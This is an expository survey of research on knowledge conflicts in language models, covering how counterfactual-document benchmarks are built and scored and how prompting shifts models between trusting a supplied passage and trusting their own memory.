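# Making language models follow supplied documents or their own memory: steering, decoding, prompting and fine-tuning

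## What a knowledge conflict is and how it is tested

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a very large body of writing stores facts in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model can also use facts from text that a user supplies with a question. A knowledge conflict occurs when these two sources give different answers. For example, a user might supply a passage that says "The capital of France is Lyon" and then ask what the capital of France is, when the model's weights favour Paris. Which city the model names depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, and any intervention used to shift the answer toward one source or the other.

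*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) sets out the terms that most later work uses. Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, means the facts stored in a model's weights during training. Contextual knowledge means the facts stated in the text supplied with the question. In the example, Paris is the memory answer and Lyon is the document answer.

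The problem matters in practice because of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. The operator can keep the documents current without retraining the model, but this works only if the model uses them. *ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older model that names a former chief executive of Starbucks although the prompt contains a text naming Brian Niccol. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. Argentina held the men's world title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model trained between those two finals has the wrong champion in its weights.

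The document is right in both of those cases but wrong in the Lyon case. Context faithfulness means answering in line with the supplied text, whether or not the text is true. A model that answers Lyon is therefore faithful but wrong, since the correct answer is Paris. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats factuality and faithfulness as two goals that trade off against each other.

Most tests use false documents so that the model's answer shows whether it came from the document or from memory. If a passage correctly says that the capital of France is Paris and the model answers "Paris", the answer could have come from either. However, a model that scores high on faithfulness in such a test also often repeats falsehoods, so a high score is desirable in real use only to the extent that the retrieved documents are trustworthy.

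Two retrieved documents may also contradict each other, or a model may give different answers to two phrasings of one question with no document at all. Fouilhé and colleagues, following an earlier survey, distinguish both cases from the context-memory conflict in the Lyon example. The interventions mainly target this last kind of conflict.

### How a transformer reaches an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it to them. Researchers also call the running sum the residual stream.

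Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its feed-forward network then processes each token's hidden state separately. Anand and colleagues write this, in slightly different symbols, as

$$m_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \mathrm{Attn}_h\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = m_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}\big(m_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, $m_i^{(l)}$ is that state after the heads have added to it, and MLP is the feed-forward network. The formulas leave out some steps that rescale the vectors.

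After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by a so-called unembedding matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the logit for Paris is 1 higher than the logit for Lyon, Paris is about 2.7 times as probable. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. In conflict tests, it usually picks the most probable token.

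Attention heads can carry both answers to that last hidden state. One head may copy Lyon from the passage while another extracts Paris from the token "France". *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) describes knowledge conflicts as a competition between such heads and places much of the stored knowledge in the feed-forward layers, as earlier studies had. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traced part of the route for country-capital questions. Two heads pass the country's name to the final position, and the weights of one of them already map many countries to their capitals.

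Because the final hidden state is a sum, a researcher can multiply a single head's contribution by the unembedding matrix to see how much that head raises the score for Lyon relative to Paris. The same method works on the whole hidden state at an intermediate layer. Fouilhé and colleagues applied it after every layer, with 500 prompts per condition, and found that the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network in every model family they tested.

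An intervention can act at any point along this path. Prompting changes the tokens, for instance by adding an instruction to rely on the passage. Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states between layers while the model runs. Other methods edit the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Still others rescale single attention heads or feed-forward layers, which changes what a layer adds to the hidden state. Context-aware decoding changes only the final probabilities, by comparing the model's predictions with and without the document. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every later run, including runs with no document in the prompt. The choice depends partly on access, because anyone can change a prompt but changing hidden states requires control of the machine on which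 the model runs.

### How researchers build the conflicts

The simplest test works like the Lyon example. Yu and colleagues put one false sentence before the question, such as one saying that London is the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries with the capitals of the others to get 62,992 prompts. The design is simple, but a single sentence is hardly a document. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same false claim, the score for the document answer rose in all 31 models they tested, by a median of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

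NQ-Swap, probably the most used of the larger tests, is built with the method of Longpre and colleagues. They started from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages, and kept the questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. Software then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity, turning each triple of question, answer and passage $(q, a, c)$ into $(q, a', c')$. In their example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and "Germany" is replaced with "Taiwan" in a passage about the US declaration of war.

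The replacement can follow several rules. Corpus substitution, the rule used for most of the researchers' results, inserts a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. Other rules insert an entity of the wrong type, one of a chosen popularity, or another name for the original. This last rule creates no conflict, so it measures how much a harmless change affects the model. The researchers graded between 80 and 100 examples per rule by hand. They judged 84 percent of corpus substitutions fluent, compared with 98 percent of the original passages, and a human reader picked the intended answer in 82 percent of the substitutions, compared with 91 percent of the originals. Some apparent model errors on these data are therefore due to faults in the data. The method takes little work and is still in use. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applied it to two other question sets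 to produce 99,094 examples.

Swapping a name without changing the rest of a passage can make the text clumsy. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives examples. One passage credits Victoria's Secret to "Patrick Denham, and his wife Gaye Raymond", because the swap replaced the name of the founder, Roy Raymond, but not his wife's. Another describes the Buffalo Bills' "between 1652 and 1674" season. Occasionally the swap leaves the meaning unchanged, as when Mark Twain replaces Samuel Clemens. A model that rejects an altered passage may be reacting to the clumsy text, and a model trained on many such passages may learn to detect the clumsiness.

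Macnoise, an alternative to entity swaps, has a language model rewrite the whole passage. The prompt requires the new passage to answer the question, stay close to the original in length, and either omit the original answer or no longer support it. GPT-4 wrote the evaluation passages and the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training passages. In the rewritten passage about Victoria's Secret, the founders are John Thompson and his wife Gaye Thompson, and the story of the embarrassed husband in the lingerie department is about John. In a sample checked by hand, the surrounding text conflicted with the new answer in 27.5 percent of entity swaps and in none of the rewrites. The rewrites also misled models more. GPT-3.5 answered 50.4 percent of questions correctly with no passages altered. With about 35 percent of the retrieved passages altered, it answered 22.7 percent correctly under entity swaps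 and 16.0 percent under rewrites.

Hong and colleagues built Macnoise to help models resist false documents. Later work on faithfulness uses the same passages for the opposite purpose, to get models to follow the document. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) uses NQ-Swap and Macnoise to measure how well a method can produce either the memory answer or the document answer on demand. Each example contains a question, the two answers, and a passage supporting each answer.

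ConFiQA adds questions that take several steps. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triples such as (France, capital, Paris), and restricted themselves to popular entities so that models would probably know the facts. GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words for each fact, and software then exchanged the true answer for a false one, along with its aliases and grammatical forms. The benchmark has three parts of 6,000 items each:

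- QA has single-hop questions, which need one fact, and that fact is false in the passage.
- MR has multi-hop questions, which chain two to four facts, one of them false.
- MC has multi-hop questions in which every fact in the chain is false.

An MR item asks for the currency of the country where the film *Gully Boy* was made. One passage has been altered to describe this Indian film as American, and a second passage accurately describes the US dollar, so the document answer is the dollar and the memory answer is the rupee. The software that altered the first passage also changed "Set in the streets of Mumbai" to "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", presumably because IN is an abbreviation for India. It left the word "Mumbai" unchanged, and passages like this one therefore contain clear evidence against their own false claim.

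An MC item asks who is head of state of the footballer Bobby Moore's country of citizenship. The passages say that Moore was an American and that the president of the United States is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. The document answer is Komšić and the memory answer is Charles III. A model that takes the false citizenship from the passages but the president from memory would name an American president, which matches neither answer. Longer chains of facts give a model more opportunities to mix the two sources in this way.

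None of these constructions guarantees a conflict in a given model, because the model may never have learned the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the smaller models in their study almost never gave the memory answer when asked who wrote a book. The same models named the right author 0% of the time even with no false statement in the prompt, so they appeared faithful to the prompt only because they had no memory to override.

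Researchers therefore ask each question without a document, or with the unaltered one, and use the answers to filter the questions. Longpre and colleagues kept only examples that the model answered correctly from the original passage. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) kept the 86 of 150 questions that each of five recent models answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. In TriState-Bench, a test introduced by *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), the model answers every question in three wordings without a passage. The test labels the model's memory right if all three answers are correct and wrong if all three are incorrect, and drops questions with mixed results. The model then receives a correct or an incorrect passage, so the test also covers cases where memory is wrong and the document is right, which the swap datasets mostly lack.

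Filtering the test examples can also make scores hard to compare. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, test on the NQ-Swap and Macnoise examples where the model had already answered from memory despite the altered passage. Because of this filter, their models score below 1 percent on NQ-Swap without intervention, and the gain from steering would differ on the full dataset.

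The wording of the question also affects how often a model answers from memory. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, one model's rate of memory answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence to complete that began with "Of course". The prompts usually include no instruction about which source to use, so a model that answers Paris to the Lyon prompt has not disobeyed one. Yu and colleagues concede that this makes their task ambiguous.

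### How researchers count the answers

Each reply falls under the document answer, the memory answer, or neither. Two of the usual measures are simple rates: the share of replies that give the document answer, $p_{\text{doc}}$, and the share that give the memory answer, $p_{\text{mem}}$. Longpre and colleagues added a third, the memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_{\text{mem}}}{p_{\text{mem}} + p_{\text{doc}}}$$

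The ratio leaves out every reply that matches neither answer, and it can mislead for that reason. Take 100 questions of the Lyon kind and an imaginary intervention with these results:

| | Document answer | Memory answer | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 / 80 = 50% |
| After | 30 | 10 | 60 | 10 / 40 = 25% |

The model now gives the document's answer less often than before, and most of its replies name neither Lyon nor Paris. The halved ratio can therefore be mistaken for a large gain in faithfulness.

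Milder versions of this occur in published results. On the MC part of ConFiQA, Anand and colleagues compared their steering vector with Context-DPO, a fine-tuning method, on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same faithfulness prompt for both. Steering had the better (lower) ratio, 17.4 percent against 22.7. But it gave the document answer in only 48.6 percent of replies, against 59.1 percent for fine-tuning, and about 41 percent of its replies matched neither answer, against about 24 percent. The ratio can also overstate how often a model answers from memory. In tests by Bi and colleagues, GPT-4o had a ratio of 94.8 percent on MC, though only 30.3 percent of its replies gave the memory answer, 1.6 percent gave the document answer, and some 68 percent gave neither. The two rates together are more informative than the ratio alone.

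Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the remaining replies from the corpus-substitution test. The model had made up nearly half of them, and they appeared in no source. For example, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", it answered "the oiled bird". A fifth were the document or memory answer in a slightly different form, such as "the astros" for the Houston Astros, which the exact-match rule had rejected. Others were different spans from the passage, and a few of these were defensible answers.

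A model can also fail to give a document's answer for reasons other than interference from memory. *MemoReason* (2026) found that models reason less accurately over documents whose entities are all fictitious, even though no familiar fact competes with the text. Accuracy partly recovered as the share of replaced entities rose from half to all, which suggests that mixing real and invented entities itself reduces accuracy.

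String matching is also less reliable when replies are long. Llama-3.1-8B was given a passage crediting John Williams and asked who performed the score of *Titanic*. It replied that it was James Horner and not John Williams, which a simple search counts as both a document answer and a memory answer. On altered Natural Questions passages, Bi and colleagues report a document-answer rate of 60.7 percent and a memory-answer rate of 69.5 percent for one model. These rates sum to about 130 percent, so at least 30 percent of the replies contained both answers. For ConFiQA they used a stricter rule, counting a reply as a document answer only if it neither negated that answer nor included the original one. *CMI-Mem* (2026) notes that longer replies are also more likely to contain the right string by accident.

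Instead of matching strings, Fouilhé and colleagues compute the probability of each candidate answer as a continuation of the prompt and take the more probable one. This method agreed closely with string matching in their tests, but it forces a choice between Lyon and Paris, so it cannot detect a reply that is neither. Zhang and colleagues have another language model judge the replies. For answers of several sentences, a judge can split the reply into separate statements and check each against the document. Faithfulness is then the share of statements that the document supports, as in *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026).

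All of these measures record whether the model followed the passage or its memory, but not whether it told the user that the two disagreed. Luo and colleagues score this separately. In the Lyon case, a reply that gives Lyon as the passage's answer and adds that the capital is Paris serves the user better than either city alone, but a strict count classifies it as an answer from memory.

An intervention can also reduce accuracy on questions where the document and the model's memory agree. Measuring this loss requires a second set of examples with unaltered passages. A dataset made up entirely of false passages cannot show whether a method that gets the model to answer "Lyon" from an altered passage still lets it answer "Paris" when the passage and the weights both support that answer.

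## How often models override the supplied document

With no intervention, recent models usually give the document's answer when a question comes with a single false document. Earlier studies seem to disagree widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares three of them, reporting about 47 percent memory answers for Longpre and colleagues, about 96 percent document answers for an experiment by Xie and colleagues, and under 4 percent memory answers for one by Chen and colleagues.

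### Three early results

The 47 percent figure appears to be a misreading. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) restates the result of Longpre and colleagues as 17 percent answers from memory and 47 percent from the document, which gives a memorisation ratio of 27 percent. The other 36 percent matched neither.

That experiment also tested a narrow kind of memory. The researchers had fine-tuned the models, which were versions of Google's older T5, on Natural Questions. The memorisation ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from the fine-tuning set, but only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers never appeared in that set. When the models answered from memory, they were therefore mostly repeating answers from their fine-tuning data, so the result is little evidence of how they treat facts learned from general text.

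Chen and colleagues used a T5-based reader that can take up to 100 retrieved passages at once, and put the same false answer into every passage that contained the true one. On Natural Questions, the memorisation ratio was 14.1 percent when the reader was trained and tested with one passage and 3.6 percent with 100. On TriviaQA, it fell from 34.8 to 8.5 percent.

Most of the effect comes from training, since a reader trained with 100 passages and then tested with only one had a ratio of 1.5 percent on Natural Questions. The top passage contained the right answer for 48.5 percent of questions, while the set of 100 contained it for 88.7 percent. A reader trained on only the top passage therefore often had to learn to produce the answer from memory. Longpre and colleagues also found that the worse the passages in training, the more often the model later ignored the passage it was given. Jeripity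 Venkata interprets the result differently, concluding that many agreeing passages outweigh the model's memory.

The 96 percent figure comes from a different kind of document. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested eight general-purpose models with two kinds of false evidence: passages edited by entity substitution, and new passages that ChatGPT wrote to argue for the false answer. In one edited passage, London is the capital of the USA but the text still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answers "Washington D.C." The models kept to memory much more often with the edited passages than with the ones ChatGPT wrote. When ChatGPT was given two of the written passages contradicting its memory and none supporting it, its memorisation ratio on questions about Wikidata facts was 3.7 percent, which matches the 96 percent that Jeripity Venkata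 quotes. The ratio was 8.9 percent for GPT-4 and 15.8 percent for Google's PaLM2.

These low ratios hold only when all the evidence supports the same answer. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage for each answer, GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4 percent, and to about 80 percent for the most popular subjects. The model itself had written the passage supporting its memory earlier, which may have made that passage unusually persuasive. The order of the passages also affected the ratio for some models. For Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, it was 33.3 percent when the passage supporting memory came first and 82.8 percent when it came second.

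Chen and colleagues found a similar preference in their reader model. After they altered a random half of the passages that contained the answer, the model gave the original answer to 52 percent of questions and the false one to 25 percent. Search results often disagree in this way, so tests with a single document probably understate how often models answer from memory in practice.

### Confidence and plausibility

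Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied how false the answer in the document was, whereas the experiments above varied only whether a false answer was present. They collected 1,294 questions in six areas, including drug doses, Olympic records and news, each with a source text containing the answer. They then changed that answer by different degrees. They multiplied doses and scores by factors between 0.1 and 10, and altered names either mildly, such as Bob Green to "Rob Greene", or absurdly, to "Blob Lawnface". The set also covers cases where the document is right and memory is wrong.

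When the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer in 60.8 percent of cases and kept its own in 32.7 percent. Claude Opus adopted the document's answer in 31.3 percent and kept its own in 58.5 percent. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90 percent of the time. A model can therefore reject false documents more often without also rejecting more correct ones.

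Two factors affected these rates. The first was how far the document's value was from the model's own answer. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

The second factor was confidence, which Wu and colleagues measured as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. For every 10-percentage-point increase in confidence, the rate of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject area. This effect is fairly weak, since even at the steepest slope, going from zero to full confidence would lower the rate by only 45 points.

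Extra documents reduced reliance on the false one. With four more documents, chosen for their similarity to the question, GPT-4o adopted the false answer in 38.3 percent of cases, compared with 58.2 percent in the matching single-document run. The same change had a larger drawback for Claude Opus, which followed a correct document in 77.8 percent of cases instead of 90.1. The number of passages therefore has no fixed effect, and the number that repeat the false claim matters more. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, stating a false capital twice instead of once raised the share of answers that followed the document to between 85 and 97 percent for every model in the open Pythia family.

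### Recent models

Jeripity Venkata tested five models from 2024 to 2026 on 450 questions about Wikidata facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. He sorted the questions into three equal bands by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each prompt contained one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", followed by the question.

In a second condition, the model first answered the question without a document. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. In a third condition, which used 100 questions, the prompt instructed the model to answer from its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the false sentence.

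| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

The subject's fame had almost no effect when the false sentence stood alone, except on Llama 4 Maverick. Fame mattered once the model had committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 then abandoned its answer on 94.6 percent of the obscure facts and 71.0 percent of the famous ones. The paper's discussion attributes the 94.6 percent to famous facts, but its results table contradicts this.

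Some of this deference occurred on questions the models could not answer correctly from memory. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62.0 percent of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 52.0 percent, and Jeripity Venkata kept the questions they missed in the test. Lack of knowledge does not explain all of the deference, though. In a variant where a single message reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence on 98.2 percent of the questions it had answered correctly and 98.3 percent of those it had answered incorrectly.

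The last column suggests a better explanation for the commercial models' behavior: they can still draw on their memory when given the false sentence, but unless told otherwise, they treat it as something the user wants them to accept. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick followed the instruction much less well.

Luo and colleagues used harder documents, which argue at length for a wrong answer in health, economics or psychology when the models demonstrably know the right one. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a multiple-choice test, the five models together chose the document's answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, an older benchmark whose false claims are often blatant. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from memory more often than the other three.

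Only about a third of the replies mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's memory. Those that did were much more likely to give the answer from memory, although some Gemini and Qwen replies mentioned the conflict and still followed the document. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the text meant for the user.

In a second experiment, the models had to use the document for a task, such as drafting a leaflet. Nearly every reply flagged the problem in the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter did so for the most plausible ones. Models are thus least likely to warn about the errors that readers are also least likely to notice. However, the models themselves scored the documents' plausibility, so human experts might rank them differently.

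### When the task calls for memory

Following the document is the wrong behaviour when the user has asked for the model's own knowledge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested this by keeping the fact the same and changing the task. They looked for answers that a model gave consistently across several wordings of a question, then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answers that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that the pull of Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

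When asked to answer from memory alone, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent if the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7 percent if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8 percent if the contradiction was absurd. The model also made the opposite error, falling back on memory when told to answer only from the passage. On that task, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its memory. The models had no such trouble copying a sentence from the passage, so they could find the relevant text but struggled to keep the unwanted source out of their answers.

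Sun and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it matched the model's own consistent answer. They took the plausible passages from datasets in which a question has at least two acceptable answers, so a reply counted as wrong could still be acceptable. The drop to 33.7 percent therefore shows how often a passage displaced the model's memory despite instructions, not how often the replies were false.

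In the table above, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6.1 percent of the time when told to use its own knowledge. That looks far better, but the two tests differ too much to show that the newer model has improved. Jeripity Venkata supplied one bare sentence and warned that it might contain errors, whereas Sun and colleagues supplied whole passages with a defensible rival answer.

### What small open models can show

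Much of the research that changes a model's hidden states uses open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some findings from these models also hold for larger ones. Given fluent false passages, both Llama2-7B and ChatGPT almost never answered the Wikidata questions from memory. Sun and colleagues found that a contradicting passage lowered the scores of all six models they tested, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-5.2, on tasks that required knowledge.

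The size of an effect transfers less well from small models to large ones. On the document-only task, GPT-5.2 had the largest gap between agreeing and absurd passages, so tests on small models would have understated the problem. Small models also fail in more ways. In ClashEval, when only the model's memory was right, 26.3 percent of replies from Llama-3, an 8-billion-parameter model, matched neither the document's answer nor the remembered one, compared with 6.5 percent for GPT-4o.

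Trends with model size are also a poor guide to how often a model will override the document. Longpre and colleagues found that the memorisation ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models answered from memory more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. If that trend continued, GPT-5.5 would often override the document, but it accepted a lone false sentence 98.4 percent of the time.

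Training after pretraining can make a model more or less likely to answer from memory instead of the supplied document. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, on questions about who wrote a book, such training lowered the rate of memory answers by 59.8 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but raised it by 61.6 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 model of the same size. They gave every model raw text without the chat formatting that assistants are trained to use, which may have exaggerated the difference. Even so, results from one 8-billion-parameter model don't show how others of that size will behave, let alone how commercial models will.

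The starting rate also limits what an intervention can achieve. A method that greatly increases how often an 8-billion-parameter model answers from the document, when that model often overrides it, can add almost nothing in GPT-5.5 if the prompt is one false sentence and a question, because GPT-5.5 already follows the document almost every time. In that setting, it would be more useful to help the model answer from memory when its memory is correct.

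## Telling the model to rely on the document

The simplest way to shift a model toward the document or toward its memory is to say in the prompt which one to use. This requires no access to the model's weights, hidden states or probabilities, so it works on commercial models available only through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to the model and get text back.

### The wordings

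Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, compared several wordings that later work still uses as baselines. For the Lyon passage, they would look like this:

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Base | The passage, then "What is the capital of France?" |
| Attributed | The passage, then "What is the capital of France based on the given text?" |
| Instruction | "Read the given information and answer the corresponding question", then the passage and the question |
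| Opinion | Bob said, "The capital of France is Lyon." What is the capital of France in Bob's opinion? |

The opinion-and-instruction prompt combines the last two. A language model proposed candidate instructions, and software kept the one that worked best on a small development set.

The opinion prompt turns a question about the world into a question about a text. A model that has memorised that Paris is the capital of France can answer the base prompt without reading the passage, but it can't work out what Bob thinks from that fact. The new question also has a true answer even when the passage is false, since Bob does think the capital is Lyon. If an application shows only the word "Lyon", its user won't see that this is Bob's opinion.

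Zhou and colleagues argue for this explanation by analogy with human readers but did not test it directly. The attributed prompt also asks about a text but had a smaller effect in their main test, so naming a speaker seems to increase the effect.

### The original experiment

The main test used GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Natural Questions passages altered by the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues. The researchers kept only the 2,773 questions that the model answered correctly without a passage.

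They also varied the demonstrations, solved examples placed in the prompt before the real question. A true demonstration has an unaltered passage and the correct answer. A counterfactual one has an altered passage and the answer that passage supports, such as "London" when the passage says London is the capital of Poland. Each prompt held up to 16 demonstrations, chosen automatically for their similarity to the test question. The table gives the percentage of replies containing the document answer, then the percentage containing the memory answer.

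| Prompt | No demonstrations | True demonstrations | Counterfactual demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.0 / 32.1 | 43.3 / 49.4 | 86.9 / 6.5 |
| Attributed | 71.9 / 14.4 | 54.1 / 37.7 | 89.1 / 4.6 |
| Instruction | 74.2 / 16.0 | 54.6 / 37.7 | 86.2 / 6.3 |
| Opinion | 79.4 / 9.8 | 60.6 / 28.7 | 90.1 / 3.7 |
| Opinion and instruction | 79.1 / 7.9 | 64.7 / 26.8 | 90.9 / 2.8 |

The memorisation ratio fell from 35.2 percent with the base prompt to 9.1 percent with the opinion-and-instruction prompt, and to 3.0 percent when counterfactual demonstrations were added. The demonstrations had the larger effect. With them, even the base prompt produced the document's answer in 86.9 percent of replies, and the Bob wording added only a few points.

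True demonstrations, in which the document and memory agree, made GPT-3.5 less faithful to the document. A model could give the answers in these examples without using the passage. The effect did not appear in Llama-2-7B, where true demonstrations lowered the ratio slightly, from 44.6 to 41.1 percent.

A second task was relation extraction, which means stating how two people or things in a passage are related. On this task, the opinion-and-instruction prompt lowered Llama-2's ratio only from 81.6 to 72.8 percent. Adding counterfactual demonstrations lowered it to 15.5 percent. But the demonstrations came from the same kind of altered data as the test, so the model may partly have learned what that data looks like.

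Accuracy on unaltered passages changed little. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 92.1 percent of the Natural Questions items with the base prompt, 90.5 percent with the opinion-and-instruction prompt, and 92.7 percent with counterfactual demonstrations added.

The opinion-and-instruction prompt also helped GPT-3.5 recognise documents that did not contain the answer. In a test of 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, the retrieved documents did not answer 50, for which the correct choice was "I don't know". GPT-3.5 chose it in 30.6 percent of these cases with the base prompt and 87.8 percent with the opinion-and-instruction prompt. Llama-2 improved less, from 14.3 to 36.7 percent. When the prompts included three demonstrations, the opinion-and-instruction version raised Llama-2's score on unanswerable questions from 69.4 to 91.8 percent but lowered its score on answerable ones from 56.5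 to 43.5 percent, so it was now declining too often.

### Results on later models

Anand and colleagues tested the opinion-and-instruction prompt on ConFiQA. Their plain prompt already told the model to answer "according to the given context", so the gains below come from adding Bob to the prompt. The figures show the percentage of answers that match the document.

| Model | One fact | Several facts, one false | Several facts, all false |
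|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 58.9 → 66.3 | 29.3 → 42.0 | 19.7 → 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.3 → 70.4 | 30.2 → 36.9 | 12.5 → 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.3 → 64.0 | 37.1 → 52.1 | 28.8 → 50.6 |

The gain ranges from 7 to 35 points and does not grow or shrink steadily with model size. Even with the better prompt, the two smaller models gave the document answer to well under half of the multi-step questions. On the questions with every fact false, Llama-3.1-8B also gave slightly more memory answers (18.5 percent, up from 17.2), so its whole gain there came from replies that had previously matched neither answer.

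In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains on other data. On false passages for MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the opinion-and-instruction prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 67.8 to 70.3 percent, while the attributed prompt lowered it to 62.8. For Qwen2.5-7B, the attributed prompt did better than the opinion-and-instruction prompt on all four datasets. All the prompts compared included demonstrations, which may have left less room for the wording to improve scores.

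The researchers also sorted Llama-3.1-8B's errors by type. Averaged over two datasets, the opinion-and-instruction prompt cut errors in which the model answered from memory by 6.0 percentage points. But errors in which it picked a wrong answer from the passage rose by 2.8 points, which cancelled nearly half of the gain.

A plain instruction can be enough for newer commercial models when the document is simple. Jeripity Venkata put "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question" before a single false sentence and told the models not to use prior knowledge. All five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed the sentence essentially every time. Most of them already did so without the instruction, so this test could hardly show a benefit. Sun and colleagues found that such instructions were less reliable with whole passages when they tested GPT-5.2.

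### Asking for memory instead

Prompts can also tell a model to rely on its own memory. Models obeyed Jeripity Venkata's instruction, "Use your own knowledge, not the document", more often when the fact was famous. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each followed the false sentence on 11.8 percent of the most obscure third of the questions, but on 3 percent or fewer of the most famous third. For Llama 4 Maverick the rate fell from 55.9 to 27.3 percent, and for DeepSeek V3 from 76.5 to 39.4 percent.

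Ignoring the document does not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini's rates for the three bands average about 6 percent, half its published overall rate of 11.8 percent. The overall rate apparently leaves out replies that match neither answer, which would make up about half of Gemini's total. That is plausible, since Gemini answered only 46.2 percent of the full question set correctly with no document. If a model never learned who directed a film, telling it to use its own knowledge can only lead it to give a different wrong answer.

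Plausible passages are harder to ignore than bare sentences. GPT-5.2 often failed to ignore them even when Sun and colleagues told it to "ignore everything given to you". Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was right made smaller models worse at ignoring the passage. These explanations lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 48.5 to 28.1 percent when it was asked to answer from memory, but raised it from 47.2 to 57.4 percent when it was asked to follow the passage.

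Repeating the passage until it was as long as the explained version also helped the models follow it, and interfered less than the explained version when they were supposed to use memory. A developer who wants a model to follow the document can therefore repeat it without writing anything new.

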